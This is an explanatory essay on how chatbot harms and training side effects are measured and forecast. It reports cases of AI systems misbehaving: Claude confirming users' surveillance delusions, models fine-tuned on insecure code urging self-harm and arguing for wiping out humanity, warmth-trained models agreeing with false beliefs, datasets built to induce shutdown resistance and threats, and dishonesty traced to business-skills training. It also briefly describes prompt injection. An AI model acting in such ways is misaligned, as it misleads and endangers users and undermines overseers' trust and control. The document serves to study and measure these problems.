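Some harms are easy to recognise in a transcript but so rare that measuring how often they occur requires searching many conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

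OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures. If 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection software found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users, the company would report 0.07%. That is more than three times the true figure, even though the software would be right about 99.95% of users.

Even with the whole text, experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

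A broader study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It examined how often a chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions, which it called disempowerment. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and wrote summaries without identifying details. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

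A transcript rarely shows what somebody went on to believe or do, so the ratings mostly describe a risk, which the researchers call "potential". Severe potential for distorting reality, as when a chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 involved a user in a severely vulnerable state. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

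Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate and still pass. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

The worst of these conversations would alarm almost any reader. In one group, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". But users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and did the same for those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting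 it. User ratings therefore reflect harm only when users recognise it, and can favour harmful conversations when they don't.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, a trend that no single transcript could show. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual, whereas a fault in the new models alone should have produced a sudden jump. More vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

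### A month of daily use

Stored conversations show how people behave with a chatbot, but not whether it changed them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice), making nine groups. The conversations contained more than 300,000 messages.

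On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused these changes. They suggested that holidays or the season might have caused them.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier than people who had been equally lonely at the start but used it less. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used ChatGPT more because they were already becoming lonelier.

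Random assignment gives firmer evidence, though only about the effects of chatbot version and conversation topic. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Fang and colleagues could detect somewhat smaller ones because they adjusted for each person's starting point. The trial provides little evidence about the heaviest users. The average participant talked to ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the most active for less than half an hour, whereas some of the people in the New York Times' investigation had spent many hours a day with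 it.

### What would people have done otherwise?

Tappin questions whether studies like these compare chatbots with the advice people would otherwise get. In one of the sycophancy experiments, the researchers told the less flattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people take a quarrel to a critic like that. They are more likely to talk to a husband, a sister or a friend, who may take their side even more readily than a chatbot does. The finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do has the same limitation, because those people were strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists.

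A flattering chatbot can appear to make people more or less self-righteous depending on what it is compared with. Suppose people rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to a flattering chatbot, 4 after talking to a critical one, and 5.5 after talking to a friend. The flattering chatbot then makes people one point more self-righteous than the critical one does, but half a point less than the friend does.

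Tappin finds the same problem in studies that favour chatbots. In a four-week trial, a chatbot built for therapy improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may make symptoms worse. In another study, people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the internet.

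Research on feeds ran into this difficulty too. The Facebook and Instagram trial compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, so it provided little evidence about an evening without either. For chatbots, Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. But the X experiment suggests that stopping may not reverse the effects of starting. Widespread chatbot use also changes the alternatives people have. In Tappin's example, the friend somebody would once have called may now be busy with their own chatbot.

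The objection that we don't know what a relative would have said in the chatbot's place is strong against broad claims about whether chatbots are good for society, but weaker against claims about steering. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs to know how the new version differs from the old one, and an experiment comparing the two can measure that. Cheng and colleagues showed that making a chatbot more or less flattering changes how people judge their own quarrels. A developer can use that result without knowing how a relative's advice would have compared.

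However, the law may require the broader comparison. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems that lead someone to make a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" means. It could mean having no chatbot, using a different version of the same one, or getting advice elsewhere.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

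Even a simple technical fault can be hard to find when each bad reply looks like a random error. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the bugs were in the computer systems that run the models, not in their training.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September.

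A worked example shows why the early reports did not stand out. Suppose that 5% of Claude's replies are normally poor, and that the wrong servers double this to 10%. When 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall share of poor replies rises from 5% to only 5.04%. For comparing two shares, the formula for the size of a trial becomes:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / D²

Here n is the number of replies staff must check in each group, p is the average of the two shares, and D is the difference between them.

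| Comparison | Share of poor replies | Replies to check in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before the bug and in early August | 5% and 5.04% | 4.7 million |
| All traffic, before the bug and at the peak | 5% and 5.8% | 12,500 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 5% and 10% | 440 |

An engineer who suspected the servers could have confirmed the fault with a few hundred replies from each kind of server, but would have needed millions without that suspicion. Detecting a fault like this is hard to separate from diagnosing it, because the fault is easy to see only when somebody knows which replies to compare.

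The second bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anyone who saw such an answer could tell that something was wrong. Anthropic found this bug faster than the first, but took eight days to reverse the change, on 2 September, which was longer than the whole GPT-4o episode. Only a small share of users saw the stray characters, and their reports arrived among complaints about the other faults.

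Claude writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and the third bug, the hardest to explain, sometimes made the software discard the most likely one. Engineers had noticed a related error in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault. The same question could then get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

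Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes of all three problems by 12 September and declared the matter closed on 17 September. The company's tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so they often could not examine the faulty replies.

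The closest case among feeds is the bug that stopped Facebook's software from demoting misinformation. Facebook's engineers took five months to fix it after they noticed the resulting surge, while Anthropic needed weeks, partly because its users' examples of odd behaviour helped engineers isolate the causes. Facebook's users could not have given that kind of help.

### Searching conversations by machine

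Feed companies also keep enormous records, largely of what people saw, clicked and watched, whereas chatbot users write down what they believe, how they feel and sometimes what they did next. Sharma and colleagues found people telling Claude that they had ended a relationship because of a false belief, or had sent a message it wrote and "regretted it instantly". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always come back to report what happened.

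A company can therefore use a model to look for some statistical harms directly in the text. Suppose an update raises the share of conversations with severe potential for distorting reality from 0.076% to 0.1%. No user could notice this, but by the formula for comparing two shares, the company could detect it reliably with about 240,000 conversations with each version. A service with 100 million conversations a day has more than 400 times that number, so in principle an A/B test on a small fraction of users could find the rise within hours, provided that the model reading the conversations makes the same kinds of error with both versions.

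Results from searches of this sort can also be reported quickly. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations from December 2025, and their paper appeared the next month. The results of the X experiment took nearly two and a half years to appear. The X researchers had the harder task, since they measured a change in people's opinions, while Sharma and colleagues mostly measured a risk.

Some dangers appear only when a model reads several conversations together. A person may hint at suicide on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and that ChatGPT can use later. OpenAI tested the summaries on cases it designed to be hard, with warning signs spread over several conversations. Safe replies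 improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to other people, but these results don't show how often the summaries help in ordinary use.

But a search finds only what someone chose to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI already had a team investigating how people used ChatGPT, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation rather than distress. OpenAI published its estimates in October, seven months after the wave of users' emails to its executives.

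That is much faster than the research on feeds, but OpenAI had reasons to start earlier. In 2020 its researchers saw people become dependent on Replika, a companion chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. These tests should help with those harms, but not with harms that nobody has defined yet.

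Privacy limits the search as well. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only separate conversations, so they could not follow a person from one month to the next. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the study of trends had to use those that people had rated. Linking a user's conversations would make slow harms easier to find, but it would also require keeping a longer record of what people confide. OpenAI compromises by keeping safety summaries for a limited period and using them only when there is a serious safety concern.

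Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own questions, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they cannot sample what other people ask it and what it answers. Potts and Sudhof had to simulate replies from newer models because they knew of no public collection of natural conversations with the latest ones, and they expect open researchers to have difficulty getting a continuing supply. The people in WildChat also knew that others would read what they wrote, so they may have confided less than they would in private.

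Researchers could recruit volunteers to share their conversations, much as the X experiment recruited people to share their feeds, but most such projects would be too small to study rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 4,965 people, the size of the X experiment's, would include three or four of them, assuming that people in that state volunteered as readily as anyone else.

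The best figures on these harms currently come from the companies, which choose what to count and whether to publish the results. Sharma and colleagues released the instructions they gave their models so that others could measure other chatbots the same way, but only people with access to those chatbots' conversations can use the instructions.

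## Can developers tell how a post-training change will spread?

In November 2025 OpenAI measured a change in its models that nobody had thought to test for. They had begun to mention goblins.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the rise especially alarming because the creatures appeared in metaphors, where any one of them was harmless and might even be charming.

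A few months later GPT-5.4 produced many more of them, and this time staff looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy gave 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of replies gives the relative rates:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

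Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

On average, a Nerdy reply mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other reply.

The prompt asked for playfulness but did not mention goblins, so it only partly explained this. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

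OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the prompt. An invented example with a million replies shows what that means:

| Mentions of "goblin" | Nerdy (25,000 replies) | Everything else (975,000 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 500 | 250 |
| After the reward | 2,000 | 1,000 |

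Goblin mentions have quadrupled both in Nerdy and in the rest of ChatGPT, so Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of them. That concentration was a good clue to the cause, but it could not rule out that the habit had spread. If OpenAI withdrew Nerdy now, the rest of ChatGPT would still mention goblins four times as often as before.

OpenAI thinks the habit then spread further through a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic rewarded in one round of training can enter the data for the next. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

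The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the rise. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and they added an instruction telling it not to mention them.

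Readable outputs did help OpenAI here. People could see the word "goblin" and software could count it, whereas flattery has no single word to search for. But the fault was the trend, and no individual reply was wrong, so one posted reply would have shown only that ChatGPT had used a metaphor.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much more alarming side effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security holes, and the replies did not disclose them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get money fast and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set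 of bad examples produces bad behaviour in general.

How often it happened depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still very high for answers of this kind.

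*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original experiment's control groups. Models trained on secure code did not turn bad, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause the change. A flaw written for a security class is helpful, but slipping the same flaw into a stranger's program is sabotage. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would do that.

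One explanation builds on that difference. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people, including malicious ones. Training on sabotaged code may strengthen a malicious persona, which then affects the model's answers to other questions too. There is some evidence for this inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar patterns of internal activity in separately trained misaligned models, and have changed the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. The paper itself looked at attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same place in every model it compared.

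Another explanation is that a general shift towards harm is easier to learn than a narrow one. To write insecure code and behave well everywhere else, a model has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to confine it to code. A general shift doesn't require that limit, and because the training examples contain only code, they don't penalise misbehaviour elsewhere. *Follow the Gradient* cites a 2026 finding that the broad solution matched the training data more closely than the narrow one and was more stable, which fits this explanation.

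Researchers have not settled on either explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss a third possibility, that new training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) expresses doubt that explanations based on personas will hold beyond the datasets their supporters used. It examines how similar the model's internal representations of the training data and test questions are before fine-tuning. If they are similar, the spread would be ordinary generalisation that people find surprising.

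The disagreement matters in practice because each theory implies that developers should check something different before training. According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers have tested the theories on different models and data, so the results cannot yet show which theory is right.

### Does stopping early avoid the problem?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model separately on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and gave the resulting models 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun.

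GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in the original study. Of the 12 open models, only two did so in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were generally more susceptible, so good results from small models offer little reassurance to a company whose chatbot is very large.

Misalignment also appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy that did not behave significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. That copy had learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven runs with misalignment, and 75% and 87% in the other two. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a far lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.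 They conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long, and that developers can avoid it.

This helps developers who test their models, but it does not let them predict how a change will spread. To know when to stop training, a developer has to test the saved copies for misalignment, and so must already suspect it. The developer also cannot set the stopping point in advance. Qwen3-235B was safe up to step 24 of 40 in one run but only up to step 12 in the other, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

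On tasks other than code, stopping early may also mean that the model learns less of its intended task. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely, and no schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equally close fit. The results may differ from those for code partly because financial advice is closer to the everyday questions used for testing. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misbehaviour was also harder to separate from the task in medical training, where stopping early prevented a spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

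Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment. The answers with the most positive votes, which a developer might well have chosen as good examples, also caused it, but to a smaller degree.

### Training for warmth

Several companies train their chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They took chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers.

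| Subject of the questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The rise averaged 7.4 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 when the user said they were sad. In one example from the study, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

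Standard tests would not have revealed this. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

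An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also tested using a system prompt, instead of new training, to make the models warmer. Errors rose again, though by less and not as consistently. So these models probably connected warmth with agreement before the fine-tuning.

Ibrahim and colleagues foresaw this side effect. Research on human conversation had found that people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write, so the team expected that training a model to be warmer would make it somewhat less accurate. The results do not show that this loss is unavoidable, because the researchers trained for warmth alone and a company could reward accuracy at the same time. But the company would need to know that accuracy was at risk, and the usual tests would not have detected the problem.

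### Business skills at Anthropic

Anthropic found a similar side effect in a model it had already released. It had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with other AI agents that might try to cheat it. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with that model, this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty.

The company left the training out of Opus 4.8. When the testing firm Andon Labs had the new model run a simulated shop, the earlier misbehaviour did not return, but the model made less money because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Leaving out the training had removed its useful effects along with the harmful ones.

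The change may also have made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that on one measure the new model's failure rate was 0.26%, against 0.07% for Opus 4.7, and strongly suspects that the missing training explains the difference. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If he is right, the company fixed one side effect and caused another in the six weeks between the two releases.

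### Good behaviour can spread too

OpenAI researchers have used the same tendency to improve a model. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, humility about what one knows, and openness to correction. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount without it. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including ones on deception, harmful advice, mental health and cheating on tasks.

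If the training had done nothing, about half of the 53 tests would have shown an improvement by chance. Well over half did, 44 in all, but many of the tests measure related things, so they are not 53 separate pieces of evidence.

Training on conversations about health alone also improved behaviour in unrelated areas, including deception. The researchers found this "initially surprising". They had previously seen bad health advice lead to broad misalignment, and this was the same effect in reverse. The improved model was also harder to push into bad behaviour through prompts or harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning comparison is weak, however, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the good traits may not explain the improved model's resistance.

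This finding weakens the argument that chatbots are no easier to steer than feeds. If good traits spread, a developer can reduce faults that nobody has listed, which a feed's engineers can't expect to do by changing one ranking weight. But developers still need to know which traits spread well. Warmth and honesty both seem like good aims, but in these two studies, training for warmth made models less accurate, while training for traits like honesty made them more truthful.

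### Can anyone tell from reading the data?

Forecasting side effects means knowing of them before training, and the obvious way to try is to read the training data.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a large set of cases for testing this. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and encouraging drunk driving, and used software to search for small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that would cause one of these behaviours without appearing to. In one version, an AI model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, a second step turned them into examples, and the software fine-tuned a small model on those examples and tested it. The software then kept the most successful descriptions, altered them slightly and tried again.

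The resulting collection, DSSE-1, contains 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized. The side effects come mostly from the data rather than from quirks of the small model, since 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models the team tried.

The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Chance was that high because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A leading AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

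The 86% should be read with caution because about 67% of the datasets in the test caused resistance to shutdown. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human experts. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown". If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model still did clearly better than the experts, with 57% right against their 21%, where chance was 12.5%.

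The search also favoured data whose effects were hard to guess, so the experts might do better with an ordinary dataset. The collection shows that such data is easy to produce, but not that developers come across it often.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on more than 5,000 questions. Each question named a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, and asked whether training the model on the data would significantly increase that failure. Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for the answers. Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

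A more structured method worked better. An AI model rated how strongly the dataset encouraged the failure in question and how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combined those ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model to be trained already showed it. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, this method assigned the higher probability to the case where it appeared about 80% of the time. On the test where guessing scores 50%, it scored 69.7%.

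That is real progress, but it would still produce many false alarms. Only about 22% of the original questions had "yes" as the answer. Suppose the forecaster is right 69.7% of the time whichever the answer is, and a developer asks it 1,000 such questions:

220 real failures × 69.7% = 153 correct warnings

780 harmless cases × 30.3% = 236 false alarms

About three warnings in five would be false, and the forecaster would miss 67 real failures. With a stricter threshold, a developer would get fewer false warnings but miss more failures.

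Chen and colleagues also used their method to remove suspicious examples from real training data. This usually reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Looking inside the model

People may be bad at reading the data because the relevant patterns are not in the meaning of the words. Two other methods instead use the data's effect on a model's internal activity.

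Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, developed one that works without any training. They run the untrained model on each example, record its internal activity at the end of the text, and average the results. Then they ask the model test questions while adding that average to its activity:

new activity = normal activity + α × average from the data

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the model starts giving biased answers, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. The method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of actual training.

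They tested it on data that made a model prefer a particular animal, place or leader, even though no example mentioned it. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each one as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

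The first two predictions are close. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but missed nearly all of a very large change, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, so the drop had little to do with hidden bias, but a developer would still have wanted to know about it. The team also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a developer who had not yet trained the model could not tell which value was best.

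In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a model to follow one value changes how often it follows others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four open models on 49 of them, one at a time. Then they gave each trained model situations in which two values conflict and recorded which one it followed. If training on one value makes the model follow another 70% of the time instead of 60%, that pair scores 0.25, because the model gained 10 of the 40 percentage points it could have gained.

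To predict these scores, the team compared the values before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity as it followed each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. This kind of comparison could reach at most about 0.89, because it assumes that two values affect each other equally.

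A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding which combinations to test first, but far too low to replace the tests. How similar two values' descriptions are barely predicts whether training for one value will also produce the other. This result may matter more to developers, because they usually work from written descriptions of the values they want.

### Who names the behaviour?

Nearly all of these forecasts answer a question that somebody has to ask first.

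| Forecast | What it requires | Does someone name the behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The data, access to the model's internal activity, and test questions about the suspected bias | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The data, a definition of the failure with ten sample questions, the model's current failure rate, and results from earlier training runs | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to the model's internal activity, and examples of following and opposing each value | Yes, as a list of 66 values |
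| Ye and colleagues, multiple choice | Examples from the data and a list of behaviours | Yes, as a list of eight |
| Ye and colleagues, open question | Examples from the data | No |

Ye and colleagues showed each dataset to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked for four possible side effects, without saying what to look for. This open question is the closest to what a developer needs. For 81% of the datasets, at least one of the four answers at least partly matched the behaviour that the data was built to cause, which is impressive because the search was designed to make these effects hard to guess.

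But making four guesses per dataset produces many wrong ones, even in this collection, where every dataset had a side effect. For 100 harmless datasets, the same procedure would give a developer 400 false warnings. Each warning does at least give the developer something to test for, and running a test is much less trouble than discovering the fault after release.

Chen and colleagues suggest another way to do without a name. Their rating of how strongly a dataset encourages misbehaviour in general had a correlation of 0.79 with how many of their 16 failures appeared. A developer could treat a high rating as a reason to test the model more widely, but couldn't use it to work out which failures to test for. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

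Some side effects may be unpredictable even in principle. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets had an effect in one training run but not in the next. When the same data and method can give different results, developers can at best estimate the probability of a side effect.

All four teams also studied simpler training than companies use, with fixed sets of examples that they mostly tested one at a time. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so separate forecasts for each change might not have predicted the flattery.

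The goblins came from reinforcement learning, where the model writes much of the data during training, so no one can read that data beforehand. A developer can still examine the reward. OpenAI found the cause by comparing the scores of replies with and without two particular words. Before training the new model, it could have made the same comparison for every common word in the existing model's replies, without anyone having to think of goblins first. But a reward for nerdiness should favour some words, such as "quantum" or "algorithm", so someone would still have had to look through a long list of favoured words and recognise that "goblin" was a problem.

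## When does fast correction make up for a lack of foresight?

Developers who cannot predict the side effects of training have to discover many of them by using the finished model. OpenAI defends this practice, which it calls iterative deployment, as a sound way to make AI safe. The company releases a model, watches what happens and applies the lessons to the next one.

The defence depends on how AI improves. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in one leap from systems that could only solve toy problems. It therefore treated early systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2 in case people misused it. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. OpenAI reasons that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from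 the current one, and that gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

The company allows for exceptions. It accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits. In that case it might test the model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release the model's inventions but not the model.

### Why trial and error can fail

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works in most technical fields. He gives several reasons why this method could fail for AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Two of them also apply to chatbots and feeds, where problems can be hidden and people may not know what to look for.

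Wentworth illustrates hidden problems with an imaginary executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. He argues that training a model on people's ratings similarly removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. ChatGPT's flattery was a fault of this kind, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test liked it.

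His main historical example of not knowing what to look for is leaded gasoline. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and a laboratory trial would have confirmed that benefit without revealing the harm. The lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but slowly and across whole populations. Detecting this would have required a test lasting decades on a very large number of people, and in effect the public sale of leaded gasoline became that test. Lead was already a known poison, so people could suspect the harm, but measuring it was much harder, and banning the fuel could not undo the damage.

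In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. Nobody has thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. No amount of testing how well the generator produces power would lead anyone to ask, and by the time somebody else thinks of it, the plans are already widely available.

### Partial success and past success

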